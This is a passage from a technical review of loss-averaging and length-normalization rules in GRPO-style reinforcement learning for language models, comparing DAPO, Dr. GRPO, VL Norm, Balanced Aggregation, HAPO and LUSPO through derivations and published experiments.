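A biased update can still improve the model, since it only has to point roughly the right way. Schwab constructs a case in which it makes the model worse. A policy has three possible outcomes: a failure of 100 steps with probability 0.1, a success of one step with probability 0.1, and a success of 100 steps with probability 0.8. The baseline is the success rate, 0.9. After division by length, the advantage is −0.009 for the failure, +0.1 for the short success and +0.001 for the long success. The short success has such a large advantage that the update lowers the scores of the other two outcomes. The long success's score drops more than the failure's, so the long success loses probability and the failure becomes more likely.

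Such a reversal happens only when responses with the same result differ greatly in length. With the probabilities above, the long success has to be more than about 33 times as long as the short one. Schwab also checked 1,176 sets of probabilities for the three outcomes. The update lowered the success rate for none of these sets when the lengths differed by a factor of 10 or less, for 3 at a factor of 20, and for 156 at a factor of 100. If all correct responses have one length and all wrong responses another, the covariances are zero and the update is an exact multiple of the true gradient, however much the two lengths differ.

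A more accurate baseline does not correct the update's direction. In a second constructed task, with several decisions per response, Schwab used the exact success rate of each request as the baseline. The initial update still pointed slightly away from the true gradient, almost exactly as it had with the batch average. Length-normalized training lost ground at first in this task but recovered and finished ahead of unnormalized training, so the direction of the first step is a poor predictor of the final result.

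### DAPO's argument

*DAPO* objects to per-response averaging because it gives each token in a long response little weight. The model then learns too little about the reasoning patterns in long, high-quality responses. Very long responses also often contain gibberish and repeated words, which per-response averaging punishes too weakly. *DAPO* attributes an unhealthy rise in response length and in entropy, the randomness of the model's choices, to this weak punishment.

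The push derived above makes the second complaint more precise. Once a response has degenerated into gibberish, its chance of success is close to zero whether it stops at 200 tokens or continues to 600. With a baseline of 0.5, stopping gets $-0.5/200=-0.0025$ and continuing gets $-0.5/600=-0.0008$, so per-response averaging encourages the model to continue. Equal token weights give both options the same push on average, so they neither encourage nor penalize the extra gibberish. The tokens that lose probability on average are those that led the response into gibberish, because they lowered its chance of success.

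*DAPO* influences response length through the reward as well as the averaging rule. It lowers the reward of responses that come close to the length limit, and this penalty grows as they get longer. Because the penalty is part of the reward, the true gradient includes it, so it can shorten responses even under an unbiased averaging rule.

### When wrong responses dominate the update

Per-token averaging has drawn the opposite complaint, that the side with the longer responses has more influence on the gradient. Huang and colleagues call this sign-length coupling. In the group of four, the correct responses contribute $400\times(+1)$ and the wrong ones $800\times(-1)$, so the advantages summed over tokens come to −400. In *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (HAPO), Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found that wrong responses were longer in training and dominated the gradient.

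AsyncWebRL, a paper on reinforcement learning for agents that use websites, treats the same dominance as a benefit under *Algorithm Design*. In its training environment, WebGym, failed attempts took 12.5 steps on average and successful ones 5.1, so with equal numbers of each, failures would account for 71% of all steps. AsyncWebRL replaces the division by length with a constant so that long failures regain their full weight, because the agent has to learn to avoid those behaviors.

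In the statistical sense, sign-length coupling is not a bias. Huang and colleagues' formula contains the term $\bar T_+\bar\delta_+$, the average length of the correct responses times their average token term. Multiplying an average per token by the average number of tokens gives the average total per response. The update is therefore the average total gradient of a correct response minus that of a wrong one. For rewards of 0 and 1 these have known values:

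$$\mathbb{E}[S\mid R=1]=\frac{\nabla J}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[S\mid R=0]=-\frac{\nabla J}{1-J}$$

where $S$ is the sum of the log-probability gradients of a response's tokens. Both sides point along the true gradient once the minus sign is applied, so giving one side more weight changes the size of the average update but not its direction.

The coupling does add noise. In the group of four, the average advantage per token is $-400/1200=-1/3$. Each advantage is this constant plus a remainder of $+4/3$ for correct responses or $-2/3$ for wrong ones. The constant lowers the probability of every token in the group, in correct and wrong responses alike, although its effect averages to zero over many groups. HAPO's experiments suggest that this noise can destabilize training when a method also loosens the lower clipping limit. In those experiments, the probabilities of important uncertain tokens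 fell quickly, the model's choices became less varied, and its responses got shorter.

### Length mass

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFF*, explain why equal token weights still change response length. A finished response of $|o_i|$ tokens has $|o_i|-1$ tokens that continue the text and one that ends it. Where stopping was a real option, raising the probability of a continuing token lengthens responses, and raising that of the end token shortens them. Counting each token with its response's advantage gives $\hat A_i(|o_i|-2)$ per response. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the total, which Han and colleagues call the length mass, is

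$$\Phi=\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\,|o_i|=G\,\sigma\,(\bar T_+-\bar T_-)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The group of four gives $4\times0.5\times(200-400)=-400$, which equals the sum of advantages over tokens. The sign of $\Phi$ depends only on whether correct or wrong responses are longer.

Han and colleagues do not regard this as a bias. They call GRPO "a faithful amplifier" of the relation between length and correctness in the policy's own samples. Lengthening a response cannot improve the objective unless longer responses are correct more often. Their analysis uses equal token weights, as in DAPO, and does not cover GRPO's original division by response length.

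Counting continuing tokens is crude, since at most positions the model had almost no chance of stopping anyway. An idealized calculation supports the conclusion more firmly. Suppose the model can adjust the probability $p_i$ of each whole response separately. Under the natural gradient, which measures steps by how much the probabilities change, Schwab gives the rate of change as

$$\dot p_i=p_i\,(f_i-\bar f)$$

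where $f_i$ is the number multiplying the response's gradient and $\bar f$ is the average of these numbers. With a weight of 1 on every token, $f_i=\hat A_i$, and if the group's responses are the only possible ones and equally likely, their average length changes at a rate of exactly $\Phi/G$. Average length changes because correct responses become more common, and they differ in length from the wrong ones.

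Applying this to the group of four, where each response has probability one quarter, shows how the averaging rules differ. Changes are per unit of step size, and lengths are in tokens.

| Change in | Per-response averaging | Per-token averaging | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | +0.0025 | +0.0017 | +0.0019 |
| Average length, correct responses | −0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Average length, wrong responses | +0.33 | 0 | 0 |
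| Average length, all responses | −0.50 | −0.33 | −0.38 |

Per-response averaging makes correct responses shorter and wrong ones longer, as Liu and colleagues argue about GRPO. The other two rules leave the average length of correct responses and of wrong responses unchanged. Per-response averaging raises the success rate more, mainly because its overall step is larger, but the optimizer largely cancels that difference in step size.

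Under per-response averaging, the average length over all responses still falls. In this idealized setting, it rises only if $1/|o_i|$ is higher on average among wrong responses than among correct ones, so that many wrong responses are short. If wrong responses are mostly the longer ones, division by length cannot by itself explain a rise in average length. A real model could still behave differently because it uses the same weights for every response, so a tendency to continue that it learns from wrong responses may spread to others.

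Length and correctness can be strongly related. Among 16,384 responses in *Unlocking the Critic*, accuracy fell from 0.92 in the shortest tenth to 0.14 at the length limit, although differences in problem difficulty probably account for much of that gap. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so only the gap within each prompt affects its length mass.

An imperfect reward can itself favor certain lengths, and reinforcement learning amplifies that preference too. When *Unlocking the Critic* used a critic's score as the only reward, longer responses scored lower, even among correct ones, so the policy shortened its answers by 35%. With the strongest correction for length, the policy lengthened them by 34%. Neither change made the answers more correct, and no averaging rule would have prevented either one, because the reward caused them.

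Giving up uniform credit can also open a way to exploit length. Han and colleagues' own method, Cliff, has a stronger model find the first mistake in each wrong response, and gives the tokens before it a higher advantage than those after it. A parameter $\lambda$ sets how much extra credit the correct part gets. With $\lambda=0$, the length mass is positive whenever

$$\frac{\bar T_+}{\bar T_-}>1-\bar s$$

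where $\bar s$ is the fraction of a wrong response that comes before its first mistake. If mistakes come halfway through, responses grow longer as soon as correct ones are more than half as long as wrong ones, whereas GRPO needs them to be longer. Larger values of $\lambda$ reward the model for delaying its first mistake with harmless text. Average response length was 1,279 tokens with GRPO, 1,506 with Cliff at $\lambda=0$ and 1,959 at $\lambda=1$, where accuracy was lower than at $\lambda=0$.

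### Why one rule cannot satisfy both meanings

It is often unclear from the terms which meaning an author intends. Huang and colleagues call both sign-length coupling and the equal weighting of responses a bias. In the description of HAPO, GRPO has "unbiased gradient contributions", meaning that correct and wrong responses balance. Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization uses "unbiased" for the opposite choice, a constant weight per token. Haytham ElFadeel calls a fixed token-budget divisor "length-invariant", even though it gives long responses more influence than short ones.

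*On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same word for a property that conflicts with a correct gradient. Schwab says the paper examines whether a correct gradient and length neutrality are compatible in different classes of policy, under explicit assumptions about what the policies can represent.

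A short argument shows the conflict. Let $f(o)$ be the number that multiplies the total gradient of response $o$. The average update raises the average of $f$. If the model can adjust the probability of each response separately, this direction matches the gradient of the success rate only when $f$ has one value for all correct responses and a lower value for all wrong ones. Equal influence for every response requires

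$$f(o)=\frac{R(o)-b}{|o|}$$

because the total gradient has $|o|$ terms. With a baseline between 0 and 1, both conditions hold only if all correct responses have the same length and all wrong responses have the same length.

Response length varies within each class in nearly every reasoning task, but the assumption of separate control is less realistic. A language model's weights affect all its responses at once, so an update with unequal $f$ could happen to match the true gradient. Shared weights can also make the update worse. Schwab proves that with separate control and rewards of 0 and 1, the natural gradient of the length-normalized update never lowers the success rate. It can lower it when a single parameter controls the probabilities of all three outcomes.

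Milder corrections for length have the same conflict. Dividing by the square root of the length gives long and short responses gradients of about the same size, but $f$ still differs between two correct responses of different lengths. The argument rules out only equal influence for every single response. Correct responses as a class can have the same influence as wrong responses as a class while the direction stays correct, because $f$ can then be the same for all responses in a class.

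### Balancing correct and wrong responses

Balanced Aggregation meets this weaker demand. Let $N_+$ and $N_-$ be the numbers of tokens in the correct and the wrong responses, and $k$ the number of correct responses. The objective for a group is

$$J_{\text{BA}}=\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i\,\text{correct}}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}+\frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}$$

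With GRPO's advantages, each class has a total weight of $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. In a large group, $N_+$ and $N_-$ hardly depend on any one response, so the rule multiplies each class's average gradient by a positive constant. The average update therefore keeps the right direction for each prompt.

The length bias can return in small groups. If only one response is correct, $N_+$ is its own length, so each of its tokens has a weight of $1/(G|o_i|)$, as under per-response averaging. Each token of a 100-token correct response then gets three times the weight of a token in a 300-token one. Groups with a single correct response are common on hard prompts, where GRPO's division by the standard deviation also adds weight.

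HAPO changes the baseline instead of the averaging rule. It weights rewards by length, as verl's estimator does, and also divides by a standard deviation computed over tokens:

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\mu_{\text{tok}}}{\sigma_{\text{tok}}},\qquad \mu_{\text{tok}}=\frac{\sum_i |o_i|\,r_i}{\sum_i |o_i|}$$

For the group of four, the baseline is again 1/3 and $\sigma_{\text{tok}}=0.47$. Tokens in correct responses get +1.41 and tokens in wrong ones get −0.71, and the sum over all tokens is zero. HAPO's baseline and Balanced Aggregation differ only in how much each prompt counts. Under HAPO's baseline, each class has weight $\sqrt{N_+N_-}/N$, which depends on the share of tokens in correct responses, whereas under Balanced Aggregation the weight depends on the share of responses that are correct. Every token of a response still gets the same advantage, so this component of HAPO remains uniform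 broadcasting, though HAPO also adjusts advantages token by token in a separate step.

HAPO's baseline also depends on each response's own length. When one response is correct and the wrong ones total 1,000 tokens, a 100-token correct response gets about twice the weight per token that a 300-token one would. HAPO therefore favors short correct responses less strongly than Balanced Aggregation does.

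Weighting the baseline by length, as SWE-2 does, also reduces noise. The baseline that minimizes the variance of the unnormalized update is an average of the rewards in which each response counts in proportion to the squared size of its gradient:

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|S\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|S\|^2\big]}$$

The squared size grows roughly in proportion to length, so $b^*$ is close to the token-weighted mean reward. With the lengths in the group of four, replacing the baseline of 1/2 with 1/3 lowers the variance by only about 11% if every token adds the same amount of noise.

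Under per-response averaging, a length-weighted baseline has a different effect. Schwab shows that if the baseline weights each reward by $1/|o|$, the update follows the gradient of a success rate in which short responses count for more:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R/|o|]}{\mathbb{E}[1/|o|]}$$

In the group of four this quantity is 0.67, while the success rate is 0.5. The model could raise the quantity without solving more problems, by shortening correct answers and lengthening wrong ones. The length-normalized update with the ordinary mean as baseline is in general not the gradient of any objective.

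### Undoing the division in GSPO

GSPO's length division sits inside its probability ratio $s_i$. LUSPO, the algorithm introduced in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, cancels it with a factor of $|o_i|$:

$$J_{\text{LUSPO}}=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_i\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)\,|o_i|$$

At the first step after sampling, $s_i=1$, and the gradient of this objective is the plain policy gradient with equal token weights.

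Clipping is a second cause of length change in GSPO, and it remains in LUSPO. GRPO clips single tokens, but GSPO drops a whole response from the gradient once $s_i$ leaves the allowed range. In the experiments, $s_i$ could rise by 0.0025 for correct responses but fall by only 0.002 for wrong ones. A wrong response of 1,000 tokens therefore drops out once it is about 7 times less likely, and a correct one once it is about 12 times more likely. Wrong responses drop out more often, so correct ones dominate the later steps on a batch. The division by length favors short correct responses, so GSPO's responses shrank during training of a vision-language model, while GRPO's grew under the same settings.

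Multiplying by the length removes the preference for short responses among the correct ones, but it does not restore the wrong responses that clipping removed. The reward in these experiments also depended on length, since it subtracted up to 0.3 from responses near the length limit.

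## What experiments on loss averaging found

In published comparisons, the averaging rules usually differ in accuracy by only a point or two, and no rule is the most accurate in every setting. The choice of rule affects response length more strongly, but results conflict on which rule makes responses longer.

### The first two comparisons

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, using competition problems from the MATH training set. Responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO but grew much less under Dr. GRPO. On five math benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave considerably shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy. The paper plots these lengths but gives no exact figures.

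A second comparison, using Llama-3.2-3B with extra pretraining on math text, had the same outcome. Accuracy and response length rose together with GRPO, which a researcher could easily mistake for the model learning to reason at length, but length grew much less with Dr. GRPO as accuracy rose.

Both comparisons changed two things at once, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the group's standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to very hard prompts, which often get long responses, so dropping it could also affect length. Liu and colleagues' best-known result, a 7B model that scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 (13 of 30 problems), is even weaker evidence, because the test is small and they compared the model with ones that other teams had trained on different data with different settings.

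*DAPO* tested per-token averaging on a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. Its developers started from plain GRPO and added one technique at a time, keeping the earlier ones:

| Technique added | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 30 | |
| Leave responses cut off at the length limit out of the loss | 36 | +6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | +2 |
| Penalize responses close to the length limit | 41 | +3 |
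| Per-token averaging | 42 | +1 |
| Replace prompts on which all responses earn the same reward | 50 | +8 |

Per-token averaging added the least. Each score averages 960 answers, from 32 attempts at each of 30 problems, and random variation in those answers gives a standard error of up to 1.6 points. A one-point gain therefore can't be distinguished from no gain.

The developers added per-token averaging when the reward already penalized very long responses and the loss already treated them specially, so less of the length problem remained for it to solve. Adding it to plain GRPO might have helped more. The developers justify it mainly by more stable training.

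### Comparisons that change only the rule

*VL Norm* is a cleaner test because it kept everything else fixed, including the division by the standard deviation. He, Luo and colleagues at Microsoft trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on math problems and on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Each batch held 128 prompts with 10 responses each, and responses could run to 3,072 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over eight answers per question. The math score combines four benchmarks, weighted by number of questions.

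| Rule | Countdown, 3B | Countdown, 7B | Math, 3B | Math, 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-response averaging | 81.1 | 82.7 | 50.9 | 57.3 | 68.0 |
| Per-token averaging | 80.0 | 80.4 | 50.5 | 57.8 | 67.2 |
| Constant scaling | 78.1 | 79.0 | 50.2 | 57.6 | 66.2 |
| Dr. GRPO (constant scaling, no standard deviation) | 75.5 | 80.9 | 50.6 | 57.9 | 66.2 |
| VL Norm, $\alpha=1$ | 84.7 | 82.1 | 50.6 | 59.0 | 69.1 |

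Per-response averaging's lead over the other two standard rules comes entirely from Countdown. On math, the three rules score within 0.7 points of each other on the 3B model, where per-response averaging comes first, and within 0.5 points on the 7B model, where it comes last.

Countdown differs because the models often exceeded the length limit on it. Per-token averaging and constant scaling give these very long responses the most weight. Runs with these two methods also showed spikes in entropy, often with sudden drops in accuracy. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens for the 3B model did not change the ranking. Per-response averaging scored 87.4, per-token averaging 84.1 and constant scaling 81.9.

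The two Dr. GRPO-style rows help answer the question that Liu and colleagues left open. On Countdown, removing the division by the standard deviation lowered accuracy by 2.6 points with the 3B model and raised it by 1.9 with the 7B model. On math, it raised accuracy by less than half a point with both models. Average accuracy across the four comparisons was the same with and without the division, so it had no consistent effect. The table gives no lengths, so we can't tell from it whether the division explains part of the length growth under GRPO.

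VL Norm treats each response's gradient as a separate measurement of the same true gradient, with noise that grows in proportion to the response's length. To reduce the combined noise, it weights each response's total gradient in proportion to $1/|o_i|^{\alpha}$, then rescales the weights to a fixed sum. The noise is lowest at $\alpha=1$.

At $\alpha=1$, VL Norm gives tokens the same relative weights as per-response averaging, which is GRPO's rule. (This $\alpha$ runs in the opposite direction from the one in the earlier family of rules.) The two differ only by an overall factor for each batch, which stops VL Norm's update from shrinking as responses get longer. AdamW already cancels most of such a factor, yet VL Norm scored 3.6 points higher than per-response averaging on Countdown with the 3B model and 0.6 lower with the 7B model. Either the factor matters more than expected, perhaps through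 gradient clipping, or chance alone can make two training runs differ by several points. If chance is the explanation, most of the other differences in the table are also too small to interpret.

*VL Norm* calls its rule unbiased, but the proof assumes that a response's expected gradient doesn't depend on its length. Correct and wrong responses usually differ in length, so the assumption fails, and at $\alpha=1$ the rule has the same length bias as per-response averaging.

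The scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run, chosen by its test score, so they don't reflect any later collapse. To measure steadiness, He and colleagues computed the correlation between training step and test score, which is 1 if accuracy climbs in a straight line. Over six settings, it averages 0.98 for VL Norm, 0.85 for per-token averaging, 0.78 for per-response averaging and 0.72 for constant scaling.

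Huang and colleagues found the opposite. They compared three rules inside the DAPO algorithm, with 16 responses per prompt and 500 training steps. They trained on DAPO-17k, which has about 17,000 math problems, and Polaris, which has about 53,000. The table shows average accuracy over six math and coding benchmarks, first at the best point in training and then at the end.

| Model and data | Per-response | Per-token | Balanced Aggregation |
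|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 → 34.5 | 36.0 → 33.6 | 36.3 → 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 → 31.7 | 35.4 → 32.9 | 34.2 → 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 → 44.8 | 48.8 → 43.6 | 49.3 → 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 → 46.1 | 48.4 → 43.5 | 48.8 → 46.4 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that per-token averaging works better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and per-response averaging on Qwen3-1.7B. Their results only partly support this. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, per-token averaging peaks higher with both datasets but finishes 0.8 points behind with DAPO-17k. On Qwen3-1.7B, per-response averaging finishes ahead with both datasets but has a slightly lower peak with Polaris.

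In all four settings, accuracy fell further from its peak by the end of training with per-token averaging than with per-response averaging. The average drop was 3.7 points for per-token averaging, 2.6 for per-response averaging and 2.0 for Balanced Aggregation. Balanced Aggregation had the best final accuracy in three of the four settings, but in two of those it led the next best rule by only 0.3 points. Its clearest win was on Qwen3-1.7B with DAPO-17k, where it finished 2.1 points ahead of per-response averaging.

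### Why the better rule may depend on the model

Huang and colleagues explain the difference between their two models with two properties of response length. The first is the spread, the standard deviation of length divided by its mean. A large spread should hurt per-response averaging, because tokens in long responses then get very little weight. The second is the gap between the average lengths of correct and wrong responses. A large gap should hurt per-token averaging, because either the correct or the wrong responses then dominate the update. During training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a much larger spread and generally a smaller gap than Qwen3-1.7B.

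This is plausible, but comparing two models cannot separate the effects of two properties. The models also differ in size, pretraining and length limit (2,048 tokens for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 8,192 for Qwen3-1.7B).

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, provide separate evidence about the spread. They found per-response averaging unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and stable on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model of similar size that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses. They then measured how much length varied in the first ten steps of training with per-token averaging:

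| Model | Spread within a prompt | Spread between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 1.10 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The two models differ mainly in how much response length varies within a prompt. The distilled model writes long reasoning on nearly every attempt, so dividing by length changes the relative weights of its responses only moderately. The base model's response lengths vary far more, and a few short responses can dominate the update. DRPO, which also averages within each response, was unstable on the base model.

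Unlike Huang and colleagues' comparison, this one involves two models of nearly equal size. It also suggests that developers could sample several responses per prompt before training to see how much their lengths vary. If the lengths vary little, the rules give nearly the same relative weights and the choice between them hardly matters. But the distilled model differs from the base model in many other ways, so the evidence that length spread is the cause is only correlational.

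### The disagreement over response length

In most of the experiments above, per-response averaging lengthened responses, especially wrong ones. Liu and colleagues saw this on small models, and *DAPO* reported it on a 32B model. Nohara and colleagues also saw wrong responses become much longer than correct ones when they used it on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, found the reverse after training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown. GRPO's responses were shorter than DAPO's and became even shorter when Lian lowered the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Some contained little or no reasoning but still earned a reward.

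Lian attributes the difference to the averaging rule, arguing in part that per-token averaging gives the model feedback at each step. That argument is wrong because both algorithms give every token in a response the same advantage. The runs also differed in other ways, since DAPO uses a higher upper clipping limit and no penalty for diverging from the reference model. The longer responses came with higher accuracy on some benchmarks. DAPO without its prompt replacement scored 53.3% on GSM8K, compared with 50.8% for GRPO, but both scored 36.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

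*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* adds two comparisons. In the first, described in the previous section, the responses of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct grew longer under GRPO and collapsed in length under GSPO. Both algorithms divide by response length, so the averaging rule cannot explain the difference.

The second comparison does test the averaging rule. LUSPO, which undoes GSPO's division by length, produced much longer responses on the validation questions:

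| Model | Length, GSPO | Length, LUSPO | Accuracy, GSPO | Accuracy, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 37.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 68.0 | 80.0 |

The accuracy figures are averages over four math benchmarks for the first model and over the 2024 and 2025 AIME for the second. The 12-point gain is far larger than any difference between the rules in the other experiments. Most of it comes from AIME 2025, where LUSPO scored 76.3% and GSPO scored 59.2%, barely above the model's 57.2% before training. GSPO's poor result there may have more to do with clipping than with averaging. The gain was smaller on the vision-language model, where GRPO averaged 44.0, GSPO 43.6 and LUSPO 45.6.

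### What could explain the opposite results

Differences in accuracy cannot by themselves explain the opposite results, because under GRPO's group-mean baseline a low success rate alone does not lengthen responses. The idealized model from the previous section, in which training adjusts the probability of each response separately, makes this precise. Let $\bar L$ be the average length of all responses and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, and let $h_+$ and $h_-$ be the averages of $1/|o|$ over the correct and the wrong responses. Under per-response averaging, the average length changes at the rate

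$$-\bar L\,\sigma\,(h_+-h_-)$$

Under per-token averaging, the rate is $\sigma(\bar T_+-\bar T_-)/\bar L$, where $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ are the average lengths of correct and wrong responses. Accuracy enters both formulas only through $\sigma$, so it affects the speed of the change but not its direction.

The direction depends on different quantities under the two rules. Per-token averaging follows the average length, which the longest responses influence most. Per-response averaging follows the average of $1/|o|$, which the shortest responses influence most. The rules can therefore push length in opposite directions on the same group of responses:

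| Correct responses | Wrong responses | Change under per-response averaging | Change under per-token averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 and 300 tokens | 50 and 950 tokens | +1.44 | −0.25 |
| 50 and 950 tokens | 300 and 300 tokens | −1.44 | +0.25 |

In the first group, one wrong attempt stops after 50 tokens and another rambles for 950. Per-response averaging penalizes each token of the short attempt much more than each token of the long one, so responses get longer, as Liu and colleagues observed. In the second group, a correct answer with almost no reasoning gets most of the credit, so responses get shorter. This fits Lian's Countdown results, in which short answers still earned a reward.

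The calculation shows that the findings need not contradict each other, but nobody has tested whether it explains them, because none of these papers reports the average of $1/|o|$ for correct and wrong responses. Huang et al. and Nohara et al. track the gap in average length, but that gap is not enough to predict the direction under per-response averaging.

Long wrong responses seem to matter in practice. Nohara and colleagues tried GFPO, which is designed to shorten responses by training on only the shortest ones in each group. When they kept the 8 shortest of 16 responses, both models they tried ended up writing longer responses than with ordinary DAPO. They suggest that the filter removed the long failures from which the models would have learned to stop rambling. Per-response averaging also reduces the influence of long failures, though less drastically.

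Two other factors can change whether responses grow or shrink under the same averaging rule. One is the training data. When the developers of LUSPO added the math problems of DAPO-17k to their image-based dataset, GSPO's responses grew instead of collapsing. They attribute this to the more complex reasoning that the added problems require. In this case, the reward itself favored longer responses.

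The other is the number of updates per batch. In preliminary runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Nohara and colleagues first used DAPO's default of 512 prompts per batch, with updates on 32 prompts at a time, and response length and benchmark scores declined. When they sampled 64 prompts and made a single update, length rose steadily and the scores stayed stable. With many updates per batch, the model in training moved further from the one that had generated the responses, and numerical differences between the sampling and training programs grew. Experiments on averaging rules vary widely in updates per batch, which may explain some of their disagreement over length.

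### Longer responses and accuracy

Response length is a poor measure of an averaging rule's quality, though several of these papers treat its growth or shrinkage as a sign of health. Nohara and colleagues trained three models with various length penalties and found that accuracy usually rose with length, peaked, and then leveled off or fell. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the best policy trained with a length penalty solved 24.7% of AIME 2024 problems at about 6,600 tokens per response. Ordinary per-token averaging without a penalty reached 19.5% at more than 12,000 tokens.

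They traced the decline to greater variation among the answers. As responses got longer, the model's most common answer to a problem was correct more often, but individual responses also differed from it more often. On AIME 2025, however, the accuracy of two models was still rising at the longest lengths tested. A rule that lengthens responses can therefore raise accuracy on a model that reasons too briefly and lower it on one that already writes too much.

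The object-detection reward in *Falcon Perception-HD* favors long responses by design. It subtracts 1 for each missed object and 0.3 for each false detection, so in a crowded scene a complete list of objects scores higher than a short one. The developers kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation and replaced per-response averaging with constant scaling.

Training raised the model's score on the most crowded test images from 72.3 to 80.5, using a measure that combines missed objects and false detections. The gain grew with the number of objects, from 1.5 points on images with at most two objects to 21.5 points on images with 300 or more. This pattern would fit the idea that constant scaling lets the model learn from long responses, but the main experiments include no run with per-response averaging, so they don't show how much constant scaling contributed. Ordinary supervised training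 on the same new data had already raised the score on the most crowded images to 77.3.

In the idealized model, both rules make responses longer on average whenever the advantage rises steadily with length. Division by length could therefore push towards shorter lists only if some short responses earned higher rewards than longer ones. The final model's responses were shorter and more complete than the original's. It listed 156 objects per crowded image instead of 182 because it stopped reporting the same object repeatedly.

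### How reliable the numbers are

Nearly all of these experiments use Qwen models, most with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Several cap responses at 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses could run to 65,536. At that length, token weights can differ much more between short and long responses, so the small accuracy differences on math in *VL Norm* may not hold for large reasoning models.

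The tables also give only one score per setting, with no measure of how much it would vary across repeated runs, and that variation can be large. One of Nohara and colleagues' runs with a length penalty failed after a numerical mismatch suddenly grew, but a second run with the same settings finished normally. An earlier setup with lower numerical precision failed both times they tried it. A single failed run could easily make one averaging rule look much worse than another.

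Small test sets add to the noise. In the math results of *VL Norm* for the 3B model, constant scaling scored 12.1% on AIME 2024 and per-token averaging scored 5.8%. The model answered each of the 30 problems eight times, so these scores correspond to 29 and 14 correct answers out of 240. On the 500 problems of MATH500, per-token averaging scored higher, 70.3% to 69.7%.

The effects of other techniques from the same training recipes vary just as much between experiments. Replacing prompts on which all responses earn the same reward added 8 points in *DAPO* and about 7 points to VL Norm on Countdown, but Lian found that it did not help. *VL Norm* found no benefit on Countdown from leaving out cut-off responses or penalizing long ones, two steps that together added 9 points in *DAPO*. A one-point difference between averaging rules on a single model and task is therefore weak evidence about other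 models or tasks.

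## Which incidental tokens end up reinforced

Tokens in a response that share an advantage can still receive different updates, depending on how likely each token was, which responses in the group happened to contain it, how the averaging rule weights those responses, and whether clipping applies. If responses are weighted equally, then on average a token that has no effect on success is neither reinforced nor suppressed. But training uses finite samples, and each of these factors can still raise the probability of some incidental tokens at the expense of others.

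### Uncertain tokens move most

The advantage multiplies the gradient of a token's log-probability, which, as the earlier noise calculation showed, is small when the token was nearly certain. Take the gradient with respect to the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. For a drawn token with probability $p$, the entry for its own logit is $1-p$, and the entry for every other token is minus that token's probability. The length of the gradient therefore lies within a narrow range:

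$$(1-p)\ \le\ \|\nabla\log p\|\ \le\ \sqrt2\,(1-p)$$

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that the scaling with $1-p$ also holds for the activations in every layer of a well-behaved network.

An unlikely token gets a large update when the model samples it, but the model seldom does. The incidental tokens most affected are therefore choices of wording on which the model is undecided, such as "So" or "Therefore" at the start of a sentence. These tokens also add most of the noise. The probabilities of later words in a stock phrase change little, because the first word makes them almost certain.

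Yang and colleagues also tested which tokens drive the update. They took batches from the GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on logic puzzles, grouped the tokens by probability, and applied the update from one group at a time. Using only the tokens with probabilities below 0.25 produced almost the same changes as using all of them. It even changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than an update computed from those tokens did. In the full update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens above 0.75 in winning responses became more likely.

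A confident token's own advantage is therefore a poor predictor of whether its probability will rise or fall, because the model uses the same weights for every token and updates on uncertain tokens also change the probabilities of confident ones. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* describes a related side effect, in which the likelihood of correct responses barely rises or even falls during GRPO training. It attributes this to penalizing all tokens of wrong responses equally.

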